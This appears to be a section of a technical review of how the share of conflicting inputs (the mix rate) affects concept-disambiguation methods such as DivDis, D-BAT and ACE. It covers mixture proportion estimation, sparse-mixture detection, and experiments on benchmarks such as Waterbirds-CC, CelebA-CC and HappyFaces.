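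Real heads make errors even on the concept they have learned, and at low mix rates this can reverse the choice. Suppose one head classifies the MNIST-CIFAR photographs with a 4.6% error rate, as Shah and colleagues' network did, and the other reads the digit perfectly. If the photograph is the intended concept, the digit head's error rate equals the mix rate. The photograph head is therefore more accurate at a mix rate of 0.1, but at 0.01 the digit head's error rate is only 1%, so random labels will favour it however many the person collects. In general, if the other head is perfect on the other concept, the intended head is more accurate only when its error rate is below the mix rate.

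Labelling only the inputs on which the heads disagree doesn't fix this by itself. In the same example, at a mix rate of 0.01, about 83% of the disagreements are mistakes by the photograph head on agreeing inputs. Targeted labelling works only if the real conflicts rank above those mistakes. That is plausible under Lee and colleagues' ranking, since a head is often less confident when it is wrong, but it depends on how well calibrated the heads are.

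DivDis's independence condition makes the ranking matter more. At a mix rate of 0.1, out of 1,000 inputs, it makes the heads disagree on 400 where the concepts agree, besides the 100 where they conflict. Suppose each head is wrong on half of those 400. The intended head is then right on 300 of the 500 disagreements, or 60%. If the ranking does not favor the real conflicts over the other disagreements, DivDis with Lee and colleagues' usual 16 labels selects the intended head only about 79% of the time. If the intended head makes all 400 mistakes, it is right on only 20% of the disagreements, and DivDis will almost certainly select the other head.

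### Estimating the fraction from unlabelled data

ACE's users need a lower bound on the mix rate, and users of any of these methods would want to know whether the deployment data contain enough conflicts to be worth training on. Statisticians have studied a similar problem, mixture proportion estimation, in which the data mix a known component with an unknown one and the task is to estimate the share of each. Here the known component is the source distribution. If conflicts are the only new thing in deployment, the unknown component's share is the mix rate.

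*Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) shows that, without an assumption about the new component, even unlimited data cannot determine what share of the deployment data is new. Suppose a tenth of the deployment photographs are new. The same data also fit a description in which a fifth are new and half of those look exactly like source photographs. Blanchard and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the new component contain not even a small copy of the source distribution, a condition later papers call irreducibility. The new share is then the smallest one that fits the data.

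*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) gives the resulting formula. For every region of possible inputs, the formula divides the region's frequency in the deployment data by its frequency in the source data. The smallest of these ratios is the known component's share. If cows on grass and camels on sand each make up 50% of the source photographs and 45% of the deployment photographs, the smallest ratio is 0.9, so the new component's share is 0.1.

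Irreducibility holds if some kind of source photograph could not be a conflict. A few unmistakable pictures of cows on grass would be enough. It fails if every input could belong to either component, as *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) points out for several related problems. The estimate of the new share is then too low. For example, if every region's share of the conflicts is at least 0.3 times its share of the source inputs, a true new share of 0.1 is estimated as 0.07.

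Other changes in the data raise the estimate. Suppose the source photographs are half cows and half camels, and the deployment photographs are 60% cows and 40% camels, with no conflicts. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, so the formula gives a new share of 20%. If there are also conflicts at a mix rate of 0.1, it gives 28%.

The source labels can correct for this. One can estimate the share of cows on grass and the share of camels on sand separately, and treat the remainder as new. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) shows that this kind of estimate works if each known class has a region of inputs that belongs to it alone, or if the known classes together have a region that contains no new classes and allows a joint estimate. Both conditions assume that the known classes still look the same. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) shows that the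 conditions for changed class balance are no longer sufficient when the appearance of the known classes changes too.

An input can also be new without being a conflict. If 5% of the deployment photographs were taken at night, and all of them show cows on grass or camels on sand, the formula counts them as new although the concepts agree on them. Daniels and colleagues raise the same problem when they suggest using novelty detection to set ACE's bound, and note that the method would have to avoid flagging inputs that come from a different setting but still follow the correlation.

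Label errors can also look like conflicts. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) describes mislabelled data with the same mixture equation. A photograph labelled "camel" with grass in the background may show a camel or a mislabelled cow, and a classifier that uses only the background cannot distinguish the two cases. Suppose a person labels 10,000 deployment photographs at a mix rate of 0.01 and mislabels 2% of them. About 296 labels will contradict the background, and 198 of these, or two thirds, will be mistakes.

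### What a finite sample can establish

Blanchard and colleagues show that any classifier that separates source from deployment inputs gives a lower bound on the share of deployment inputs that are new. The bound is 1 − d/s, where d is the share of deployment inputs classified as source-like and s is the share of source inputs classified as source-like. If d is 85.5% and s is 95%, at least 1 − 0.855/0.95 = 10% of the deployment inputs are new.

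A finite sample requires raising the first share and lowering the second by a margin of error. For a classifier trained on separate data, with margins from Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence, the 10% in this example falls to a guaranteed 0.2% with 1,000 held-out photographs of each kind, and to 7% with 10,000 of each.

This also shows why a count of conflicts isn't enough to describe a dataset. Suppose the classifier flags every conflict but also 5% of source-like photographs. By this calculation, detecting anything new takes about 970 photographs of each kind at a mix rate of 0.1, including about 97 conflicts, and about 97,000 at 0.01, including about 970 conflicts. When conflicts are ten times rarer, it takes ten times as many of them, because there are more false alarms to distinguish them from. Blanchard and colleagues' bound for training such a detector scales in the same way.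 Its limit on the detector's excess misses is proportional to one over the new share, and roughly to one over the square root of the sample size. If the detector never flagged a source-like photograph, a single flagged photograph would be enough, and the requirement would return to 3/*r*.

There is no corresponding upper bound. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the distributions, no useful upper confidence limit on the new share exists, since the new component can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from the old one. For the same reason, no estimator has a guaranteed rate of convergence. For any sample size, there are distributions on which its average error stays above a fixed constant. (The exception is when there are only finitely many possible inputs.)

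This leaves a gap for ACE. Under complete correlation, every conflicting input is new, so the new share is at least as large as the mix rate. A sample can show that the new share is above some value, but this doesn't put a lower bound on the mix rate, because some of the new inputs may be night photographs rather than conflicts. An upper bound on the new share would also be an upper bound on the mix rate, but a sample cannot provide one without further assumptions.

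Practical estimators assume more. In *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021) train a classifier to separate the known component from the unlabelled data, then look for a score above which all unlabelled inputs come from the known component. They estimate that component's share of the unlabelled data by dividing the fraction of unlabelled inputs above the score by the fraction of known inputs above it. If such a score exists, the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

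Their results suggest that this is too coarse for rare conflicts. With a true share of 0.5, their best method's error was 0.3 percentage points on a task with two handwritten digits, 2.6 points on a CIFAR task, and 7.8 points on cats and dogs, using a standard image network for the last two. If only 1% of inputs conflict, the last two errors are larger than the share being estimated. The errors might be smaller when almost all inputs come from the known component, but these tests did not cover that case.

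Several newer methods replace irreducibility with other assumptions:

- Zhu and colleagues correct the bias if the user can say, for some region, how likely an input there is to come from the known component. A person who labels part of the data could supply this.
- Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, assume a particular form for the ratio between the components' densities. This allows the new class to overlap with the known ones and gives confidence intervals for the shares.
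- Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, use conditional independence given the component, and provide tests of that assumption. The animal and the ground would be a poor pair of features for this, because among conflicting photographs each one determines the other.

All of these methods also need features that distinguish conflicting inputs from the source data. In the balanced example of 1,000 photographs, half show cows and half show grass, as in the source data, so only the combinations of animal and ground are new. Ordinary training tends to produce a network that has learned only the background, and such a network gives a cow on sand the same score as a camel on sand. Estimating the mix rate therefore requires some information about the second concept, which the disambiguation method is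 supposed to provide.

### Detecting a very small group

Finding out whether any conflicts exist is easier than estimating how many there are. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, study the detection problem when each input has a single score. Ordinary inputs have scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a small fraction ε of inputs have scores from the same distribution shifted up by μ. They ask how large μ must be for a test to detect that ε is not zero.

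They write ε as *n* to the power −β and μ as √(2*s* ln *n*), where *s* measures the strength of the signal. As *n* grows, reliable detection is possible if *s* exceeds

- β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

and below this boundary every test fails. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) gives the same boundary the other way round, as the smallest detectable fraction for a given strength. The table applies it to 10,000 deployment inputs.

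| Shift in the conflicts' scores (standard deviations) | Smallest detectable fraction | Inputs in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 61 |
| 2 | 0.14% | 14 |
| 3 | 0.02% | 2 |

These limits apply to very large samples, and Donoho and Jin warn that the required sample can become enormous close to the boundary. Still, it can be possible to detect the presence of a group that makes up well under 1% of the sample if its scores are clearly different.

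Their test, called higher criticism, reaches the boundary even when ε and μ are unknown. It converts each score to a p-value, compares the share of p-values below each cut-off with the share expected by chance, and takes the largest standardised excess.

One of their simulations shows why detecting a group is different from finding its members. They drew a million scores and replaced 1,000 of them with scores shifted by 2.04. According to their theory, the best way to detect a shift of this size is to count the scores above twice the shift, or about 4.07. About 44 scores should exceed that value, compared with about 23 if there were no shifted group, which is a clear excess. But only about 21 of those 44 belong to the group, and the other 979 or so members are below the cut-off. A user would know that conflicts exist but would have few good candidates for a person to label or for ACE to select.

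The test also requires knowing the exact distribution of scores for ordinary inputs. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) covers extensions to other distributions, but the basic test still compares scores with a specified one. For photographs, one would have to get that distribution from source data, and a new camera could change it. If the scores of ordinary inputs were spread 4% more widely, about 45 would exceed 4.07 even if no inputs were conflicting.

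A person can measure the mix rate more dependably by labeling a random sample of deployment inputs for both concepts. If 10 of 100 photographs conflict, the 95% confidence interval is 5% to 18%, so an assumed lower bound of 0.05 is reasonable for ACE's pooled variant. If none of 300 conflict, the mix rate is probably below 1%. This method takes more labels than head selection, and the person has to know what the competing concept is. If nobody knows, the user has to rely on indirect signals, such as how ACE's loss changes as its bound rises.

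## Experiments varying the fraction for DivDis and D-BAT

The papers that introduced DivDis and D-BAT tested the methods on deployment data with many conflicting inputs, and neither varied the mix rate systematically. Benoit and colleagues later varied it from 0 to 1, and their results show how much the methods' performance depends on it.

### DivDis with plentiful conflicts

On Waterbirds-CC, where the deployment data have a mix rate of 0.5, Lee and colleagues got 82.4% worst-group accuracy with DivDis and 7.0% with ordinary training. Random guessing would score 50%.

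They ran the same comparison on five other tasks. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent and includes Group DRO, an existing method that gives the most weight to the group with the highest loss.

| Intended concept / competing concept | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird / background (Waterbirds-CC) | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| Sentence relation / negation word (MultiNLI-CC) | 22.8 | 39.8 | 71.5 |
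| Open mouth / lipstick | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| Attractive / smiling | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| Wavy hair / high cheekbones | 71.9 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| Heavy makeup / big lips | 23.0 | 21.7 | 73.5 |

Group DRO works by giving more weight to labelled examples where the attributes conflict, and these source data have none, so it should be an easy baseline to beat. DivDis still did worse than both Group DRO and ordinary training on wavy hair. Ordinary training already did fairly well on that task, so there was less to gain from a second head. The two attributes may also be correlated in the deployment photographs, in which case the heads should not be trained to be independent.

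The gain on Waterbirds-CC is probably smaller than 75 points. Benoit and colleagues reran DivDis with the same kind of network and pretraining, and got 70.5% for DivDis and 30.1% for ordinary training. They used a different release of the dataset and turned off the random image alterations that DivDis normally applies during training. Their results differ from those of Lee and colleagues mostly in the baseline, and their 30.1% is close to the 34.8% that Lee and colleagues reported for a pair of independently trained classifiers. A gain of 40 to 50 points at a mix rate of 0.5 seems a safer estimate.

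DivDis also needed few labels. On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, Lee and colleagues compared three ways of using between 4 and 128 labelled deployment images:

- Ordinary training added them to the source data, and all of them were conflicting images.
- Deep Feature Reweighting trained an ordinary classifier, then retrained its last layer on a set with equal numbers from each group.
- DivDis used them only to choose between its two heads.

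DivDis with 4 labels beat both other methods with 128 labels. But DivDis also had the unlabelled deployment data, which on Waterbirds-CC included 599 conflicting images, and the other two methods did not use these images. The comparison shows that a large supply of unlabelled conflicts can replace many labelled ones, but 4 labels might not be enough if unlabelled conflicts were rare.

At a mix rate of 0.5, four randomly chosen images include at least one conflicting image 94% of the time. At 0.01, this falls to 4%, so a user would have to rely on ranking the images by disagreement. On MNIST-CIFAR, one label chosen that way was enough, again with decorrelated deployment data. But the other methods would also need more labels. At a mix rate of 0.01, finding 128 conflicting images by labelling at random takes about 12,800 labels.

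The heads can fail to learn a concept even when conflicts are plentiful. Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on collages of four small images: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a CIFAR photograph. All four predicted the label in the source data but were independent in the deployment data. If each is balanced, at least two disagree on seven out of eight deployment collages. Even so, the best of four heads got only 53.4% on the photograph, where chance is 50% and the reported upper bound is 68.7%. On the digit, the best head got 99.4%.

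### D-BAT and the choice of disagreement data

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT finds the second concept in a simple case. Each input has a binary colour and a binary shape, which always match in the source data. The first model uses colour. The deployment data contain only inputs whose colour and shape differ, so a second model that disagrees with the first on all of them must give the label that matches the shape. The second model also fits the source labels, which match the shape too, so it predicts shape on every input.

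This proof covers only a mix rate of 1, where the features conflict on every input. Pagliardini and colleagues conclude more broadly that D-BAT should work as long as the deployment data contain the features in different combinations, but the proof doesn't establish this for lower mix rates or give a minimum mix rate.

Their experiments included deployment inputs on which the two features agree. In one task, each of the ten digits had its own colour in the source data and a random colour in the deployment data. A random colour matches the digit one time in ten, so the mix rate was 0.9. Two other tasks used images that combined a digit with a second object, which was a piece of clothing in one task and a car or truck in the other. The digit and object were matched in the source data but paired at random in the deployment data, so they agreed half the time and the mix rate was 0.5.

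They then repeated the experiments with deployment data from a different distribution than the test data. For the coloured digits, they trained and tested on the digits 0 to 4 and used 5 to 9 for disagreement. For the paired images, they kept the zeros and ones but replaced the coats and dresses with other clothing, and the cars and trucks with other photographs, such as frogs and cats. For Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for cancer detection, they took the unlabelled images from a different hospital than the test images.

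| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, deployment data like the test data | D-BAT, different deployment data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3 (27.1 with five digits) | 90.2 | 90.1 |
| Digit and clothing | 52.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 |
| Digit and car or truck | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 | 93.1 | 88.8 |

These are average accuracies in percent. The two paired-image results in the third column matter most because they come from a mix rate of 0.5, where D-BAT's loss favours disagreement on inputs that the two concepts label alike. D-BAT still reached 94.8% with clothing, so it can work well some way from the mix rate that suits its loss, at least when the second concept is fairly easy to learn.

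The 73.3% for cars and trucks is harder to interpret because it is an average over a test set in which half of the images are conflicting. A model could get this score by being right on 73% of each half, or by being right on every agreeing image and only 47% of the conflicting ones. The second case would mean that the model still relied on the digit much of the time.

The results in the last column bear on whether the deployment data need true conflicts at all. A frog is neither a car nor a truck, so an image that pairs a zero with a frog isn't a true conflict. It can still be useful, because the first model labels it by the digit and the second model has to use a different feature. Such images worked almost as well as true conflicts with clothing, but two thirds of the gain disappeared with photographs. One possible reason is that a network can detect that a frog isn't a vehicle and reverse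 its answer only on such images, the shortcut that Pagliardini and colleagues warn about. Substitute data may therefore help a user who has few true conflicts, but these results suggest that the benefit depends heavily on the task.

D-BAT made less difference on datasets where the labels were less ambiguous about which concept to learn. On the original Waterbirds, where 5% of the labelled images are conflicting, it raised average accuracy from 86.0% to 88.7%. On Office-Home, a set of photographs and drawings of everyday objects, a single D-BAT model was no better than an ordinarily trained one, within the margin of error, for either choice of deployment data.

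### Varying the mix rate

Benoit et al. (ICLR 2024) directly tested the effect of the mix rate. They used MNIST-CIFAR and its clothing version, with completely correlated source data, and varied the mix rate of the deployment data by changing how many images followed the source pairing.

They trained LeNet, a small image network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, using D-BAT, DivDis and DivDis-Seq, their version of DivDis that trains the heads one after another. The test images always had a mix rate of 0.5, and the correct label came from the photograph or the clothing. An oracle then picked the most accurate head, so the results measure whether any head learned the intended concept, but not whether that head could be identified without an oracle.

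D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1 and both versions of DivDis did best at 0.5, as expected from their loss functions. At other mix rates, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, a large drop given that chance accuracy is 50%. The clothing version showed the same pattern.

Below a mix rate of 0.5, all three methods got worse as conflicts became rarer, approaching chance as the mix rate approached 0. Chance is expected at 0, where the deployment data contain nothing that separates the two concepts.

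The difference between the two best points therefore matters mostly at mix rates between 0.5 and 1, where D-BAT improves and DivDis declines as conflicts become more common. A deployment in which most cows stand on sand is unusual. In the more realistic range below 0.5, both methods are below their best points and benefit from more conflicts.

### A larger dataset

Benoit and colleagues repeated the test on CelebA-CC, with hair colour as the intended concept and gender as the competing one. They used three mix rates and reported average accuracy in percent.

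| Mix rate | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| 0.5 | 82.8 | 86.1 |
| 0 | 74.6 | 73.2 |

Each method again did best at the mix rate expected from its loss, but the differences were much smaller. Lowering the mix rate from 1 to 0.5 reduced D-BAT's score by 1.8 points, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 reduced DivDis-Seq's by 1.3. Even at a mix rate of 1, D-BAT was not ahead of DivDis-Seq, and the two scores were within their standard deviations. On this dataset, the choice between the two losses mattered less than whether the deployment data had any conflicts, since lowering the mix rate from 0.5 to 0 reduced D-BAT's score by 8.2 points and DivDis-Seq's by 12.9.

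The scores at 0 are also well above chance. In the CelebA validation data, gender and hair colour conflict on 44% of images, so a classifier that used only gender would get about 56% right. If the test data have a similar composition, the heads had learned a good deal about hair colour from the source labels alone. Hair colour is fairly easy to detect, and a network trained in the ordinary way may not ignore it as completely as LeNet ignores the photograph in MNIST-CIFAR. The drop in score when there are no conflicts therefore depends on how strongly the network is biased toward the wrong concept to begin with.

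This table provides limited evidence about rare conflicts. It reports average accuracy, which hardly reflects performance on blond men because there are so few of them. It also has no entry between mix rates of 0 and 0.5, so it doesn't show how quickly DivDis-Seq improves within that range. If DivDis-Seq improved linearly between those two points, it would score about 76% at a mix rate of 0.1. If most of the improvement came from the first few conflicts, it could score close to 86% there.

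### Retuning the diversity weight

The methods may have failed because the weight on the deployment loss was wrong for the mix rate. The main MNIST-CIFAR experiments used large weights, 5 for D-BAT and 50 for both versions of DivDis, because Benoit and colleagues wanted to see what happens when training fully minimizes the deployment loss. Pagliardini and colleagues had used weights of at most 1.

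To check this, Benoit and colleagues trained D-BAT and DivDis on MNIST-CIFAR with a range of weights. They picked the best weight separately for each mix rate, using labelled validation images with a mix rate of 0.5. The pattern hardly changed, with D-BAT still doing best at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5. This is a strong test because the tuning used information that a real user with only completely correlated labels wouldn't have.

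The weight controls how strongly the deployment loss influences the heads, while the mix rate determines which solution that loss favors. At a mix rate of 1, for example, a larger weight moves DivDis's heads closer to disagreeing on only half of the inputs. A smaller weight leaves them closer to the result of ordinary training, which on MNIST-CIFAR is to classify by the digit. Neither change makes the true pair the best solution for the deployment loss.

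In theory, the weight can be too large or too small when conflicts are rare. In these experiments, larger weights generally gave higher accuracy, which suggests that too little pressure to disagree was the more serious problem for LeNet. This may not be true of networks that learn the second concept more easily.

Lee and colleagues are more optimistic about tuning. On the original Waterbirds and on CelebA, they found that the settings with the best accuracy on held-out source data also tended to have the best worst-group accuracy in deployment, so a user could tune DivDis without deployment labels. However, their deployment data had many conflicts, and the original Waterbirds source data also contain some. Under complete correlation, a user can tell from source accuracy when the weight is so large that the heads misclassify source images, but not when it is too small, because two heads that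 both rely on the digit also score perfectly.

Adding heads didn't help either. On Waterbirds-CC, Benoit and colleagues found that going from two heads to five didn't meaningfully improve either method. DivDis got worse with many more heads, up to 64. The researchers suspect that training no longer minimizes the deployment loss well when that loss is averaged over so many pairs of heads.

### How far the sweep applies to rare conflicts

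The MNIST-CIFAR experiments are good evidence that the mix rate itself affects performance. The source data, network and test set stayed the same while the pairing of deployment images changed, so differences in image quality or test difficulty cannot explain the result. The similar result on CelebA-CC makes it less likely that the effect is limited to artificial images.

These experiments are much weaker evidence about the smallest workable mix rate, because the sweep has few points at low rates and its outcome at 0 follows from the problem itself. A method that worked down to 0.05 and then collapsed would be far more useful than one that declined steadily from 0.5, but telling them apart requires closely spaced measurements between 0 and 0.1.

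With a deployment set of fixed size, halving the mix rate also halves the number of conflicting images. The drop below 0.5 could come from the losses, which increasingly favour disagreement between the heads on non-conflicting images as the mix rate falls, or from the heads having too few conflicting images to learn from. More data would help only in the second case. Holding the number of conflicting images constant while adding non-conflicting ones could separate the two explanations. Another approach is to compare these methods at low mix rates with a method whose loss still suits such data, as Daniels and colleagues later did with ACE.

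Several features of the design probably make the results better than a user should expect at the same mix rate. The oracle always picks the better head, whereas a person with a few random labels could pick the wrong one, especially when conflicts are rare. The two kinds of conflict were equally common in MNIST-CIFAR, unlike in most realistic data. Each concept also occupied its own part of the image, and no third feature predicted the label. In real photographs, two heads could disagree about lighting or camera angle instead.

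The choice of network could have the opposite effect, because LeNet was not pretrained. A network that already has good features for cars and trucks might need fewer conflicts to learn the second concept. Benoit and colleagues found that architecture and pretraining can matter as much as the deployment data, so a threshold measured with LeNet wouldn't transfer directly to a larger model.

They propose two remedies for a poor mix rate. The first is to combine the DivDis and D-BAT losses in proportions that depend on an estimate of the rate. This may help for rates between 0.5 and 1, which lie between the two methods' best points, but neither loss is designed for rates well below 0.5, and small rates are hard to estimate. The second is to collect unlabelled data with a suitable mix rate. This is more promising when someone already suspects what the competing concept is, because they can look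 for specific images, such as cows on sand and camels on grass.

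## Experiments at low fractions: HappyFaces and ACE

Benoit and colleagues took few measurements at mix rates close to zero, so their sweep can't show where the methods stop working. Two other projects concentrated on low rates: HappyFaces, a benchmark that the company Aligned AI released in 2022, and the 2025 study that introduced ACE. The projects are not independent, since Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman worked on both and Aligned AI partly funded the ACE study.

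### The HappyFaces benchmark

Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes a set of photographs of smiling and non-smiling faces, each with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labelled images, "HAPPY" always appears on smiling faces and "SAD" on the others. The unlabelled images include all four combinations of expression and word, at a mix rate that the experimenter chooses. The validation set has equal numbers of all four, and the company kept back a similar test set.

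Entrants have to produce two classifiers from this data, one that classifies images by the expression and one that classifies them by the word. They can use the unlabelled images, but not information about which combination an image belongs to.

As with the cows and camels, the labelled images don't show which classifier the developer wants, so a person decides by labelling one conflicting image. Aligned AI considers this a more efficient use of the person's time than having a system ask for a label whenever an image looks unfamiliar.

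The benchmark has two scores:

- the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers get more than 90% of the test images right
- the average performance over mix rates from 0 to 30%, where 1 is perfect

Aligned AI compared DivDis with its own then-unpublished method, "extrapolate", and with a variant of extrapolate tuned for low mix rates. The best performance at a mix rate of 10% was 0.925, and the best average over mix rates from 0 to 30% was 0.903.

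### How good those scores are

Both numbers look better than they are, because a method can score 0.75 with almost no ability to tell the word from the expression. If both classifiers use the word, they get the word right on every test image and the expression right on half of them, which averages 75%. The average is also 75% if both use the mouth, or if they guess at random on images where the word and expression conflict and are right on the rest.

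A score of 0.925 is 70% of the way from 0.75 to 1. If the classifiers made no mistakes on agreeing images, they got about 85% of the conflicting ones right. The average of 0.903 is 61% of the way, but it includes a mix rate of 0, at which even a very good method would probably score close to 0.75.

Together, the two scores also put a rough limit on performance below 10%. If the method that scored 0.925 at 10% did at least as well at every rate from 10% to 30%, that range contributes at least 0.617 to its overall average. No method averaged above 0.903, so the range from 0 to 10% contributes at most 0.286, which means an average there of at most 0.86. A steady rise from 0.75 at 0% to 0.925 at 10% would average 0.84. The scores are therefore consistent with performance that declines steadily as the last conflicts disappear, but not with a method that works almost as well at 2% as at 10%. The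 assumption could be wrong for the variant tuned for low rates, which might do worse at 30% than at 10%.

Some features of the benchmark make 10% an optimistic figure for other settings. The conflicts are evenly split between the two kinds in the validation set, and the face and the word are in different parts of the image. A developer who picks a variant tuned for low mix rates also has to know that conflicts are rare. The scores are broken down only by mix rate, so they don't show whether the share or the number of conflicting images limited performance below 10%.

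### The aim of learning from one image

Aligned AI eventually aims to develop a method that can detect the ambiguity from a single image, or even from a hypothetical image that the system predicts. The mix rate would then be irrelevant, since one conflict would be enough.

Disambiguating concepts from a single image is much harder than the benchmark. One image can show only one kind of conflict, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. Two heads can disagree on this image because one uses the word and the other uses the mouth, but they can also disagree because one has memorised the image. The first outcome would probably be more likely only if the network already had separate features for faces and words. The image would then only have to make the second concept relevant, and the network wouldn't have to learn that concept from it.

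An informal demonstration shows that a person, at least, can choose between classifiers using very few images. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated an old story about a tank detector that learned the weather instead. They fine-tuned a pretrained image model on pictures of tanks on bright days and of forests without tanks on dark days, and the model learned to use brightness. Their method then used unlabelled pictures, in which brightness and tanks were less strongly linked, to find a second classifier. A person could tell which classifier detected tanks by looking at only the two pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most.

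But conflicts seem to have been common in those unlabelled pictures, since the first classifier no longer clearly separated tanks from empty forest. Leask and colleagues give no mix rate or accuracy. Their demonstration is evidence that a person can choose between two concepts from two images, but not that a network can learn the second concept from so few.

### Objections to the benchmark

One commenter argued that HappyFaces is really a clustering problem, and described a simple way to solve it:

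1. Sort the unlabelled images into four clusters.
2. Use the labelled images to identify the cluster that is mostly "happy" (A) and the one that is mostly "sad" (B). Call the other two C and D.
3. Build one classifier that puts A and C together against B and D, and another that puts A and D together against B and C.

The commenter did not expect this to win, because the first step ignores the labels. They suggested a clustering algorithm that uses the labelled images as examples of two of the clusters. They added that if general clustering does badly, two classifiers may not be enough to cover every way the concepts could separate.

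The comparison seems right and helps explain why low mix rates are hard. At a mix rate of 0.5, all four clusters are the same size, but at 0.1, C and D each contain about 5% of the images. Photographs of faces also differ in hair, age and lighting, so an algorithm that has to make four clusters could easily split A by hair colour before it found a group as small as C. Like clustering, ACE partly depends on the assumption that the boundaries between concepts run through regions with few inputs.

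Another objection was about built-in knowledge. Someone planning a hackathon asked how to stop entrants from cropping the images to show one classifier only the face and the other only the word. The answer was to ask them not to, because cropping relies on the entrant knowing what the two features are. The first commenter agreed that cropping would be cheating in a benchmark, but pointed out that a customer buying a safety product would want it to include as much domain knowledge as possible.

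Aligned AI agreed that companies should employ engineers who know the domain. It described HappyFaces as a toy model of a tool that would supplement those engineers' work by detecting and correcting unexpected splits between concepts in a deployed system. The commenter accepted this.

Cropping out the word removes the need for conflicting inputs. A classifier given only the top of each image has no access to the word, so it has to learn the expression from the labelled images alone, even at a mix rate of 0. Domain knowledge can replace conflicting inputs in this way when someone has already thought of the competing concept. Disambiguation methods are most useful when nobody has thought of it, and in that case they depend on conflicting inputs.

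### The 2023 hackathon

The hackathon could have provided independent scores at a low mix rate. In the discussion of the benchmark, its organiser was advised to set two challenges, at mix rates of 0.5 and 0.1. EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023) used only 0.5.

The main dataset, human_age, has photographs of young and old people with the word "young" or "old" written on them. Entrants got 20,000 labelled images in which the word always matched the face, and about 70,000 unlabelled images with the four combinations of face and word in equal numbers. Their score was their accuracy on the unlabelled images. They could submit several times to test different hypotheses, so they could use the leaderboard to select a head. If a classifier used only the word, it would score 50%, and the entrant would know to try the other head.

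As a baseline, EffiSciences trained DivDis on part of human_age, at the mix rate that suits DivDis best, and got 64% accuracy. On a smaller practice set, which replaced age with hair colour, DivDis got 97%. If the DivDis head was right on all the agreeing images in human_age, it was right on only 28% of the conflicting ones, so it would still have classified most of those by the word. Age is harder to recognise than hair colour, and the difficulty of the concept seems to have mattered more here than the share of conflicting images. A threshold measured with smiles may therefore be too low for a less visible concept.

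EffiSciences named the winners without giving their scores, so the contest didn't establish how much better than 64% a method can do. Built-in knowledge was also a problem again, because the rules banned labelling by hand but allowed models pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A reader asked EffiSciences whether an entrant could pick out the internal features of such a model that respond to faces and train on those.

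### The ACE sweep

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, DivDis and D-BAT at mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. They ran ACE with two assumed lower bounds, 0.1 and 0.5, and repeated every run with three random seeds.

The ACE experiments used six datasets. Three are artificial: MNIST-CIFAR, a version of it with clothing images, and a two-dimensional task whose points cluster tightly in the middle of each quadrant, leaving gaps that suit ACE. The other three are Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and the two-label version of MultiNLI-CC. For the image datasets, all the methods used ResNet-50, which is much larger than the LeNet in Benoit and colleagues' experiments.

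The main score is accuracy averaged over both concepts, compared with the same score for ordinary training. Daniels and colleagues use test labels to match heads to concepts, so the score does not reflect the difficulty of choosing a head.

ACE did better than DivDis and D-BAT when its assumed bound held and was fairly close to the true mix rate. This condition favours ACE with a bound of 0.1 at a mix rate of 0.1, and with a bound of 0.5 at a mix rate of 0.5. The 0.5 bound also holds at 0.75 and 1.0, though more loosely, and ACE's expected advantage is smallest at 1.0 because D-BAT's assumption is correct there. Neither bound fits well at 0.25, where 0.1 is less than half the true rate and 0.5 is twice it. DivDis and D-BAT were both sensitive to mix rates that didn't suit their losses, as the theory predicts.

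The unbalanced labels in the realistic datasets also matter for DivDis. Daniels and colleagues used the label shares to calculate how often its heads must disagree to be independent in CelebA-CC and MultiNLI-CC, and the table shows the results.

| True mix rate | Balanced concepts | CelebA-CC | MultiNLI-CC, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
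| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

On CelebA-CC, the disagreement DivDis requires is within 0.1 of the true mix rate at rates of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, and is far too high only at the two lowest rates. DivDis should therefore do well over a wider range of mix rates on this dataset than on MNIST-CIFAR, but rare conflicts remain a problem on both.

### When the assumed bound is wrong

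In theory, a bound that is too low gives ACE too little to learn from, which explains why its advantage depends on a tight bound. A bound that is too high should be worse, because it trains the heads to make mistakes.

On the three realistic datasets, ACE with a bound of 0.5 roughly matched or beat the worst-group accuracy of every other method, including ACE with a bound of 0.1, across the mix rates. This is surprising because the 0.5 bound was five times too high at a mix rate of 0.1.

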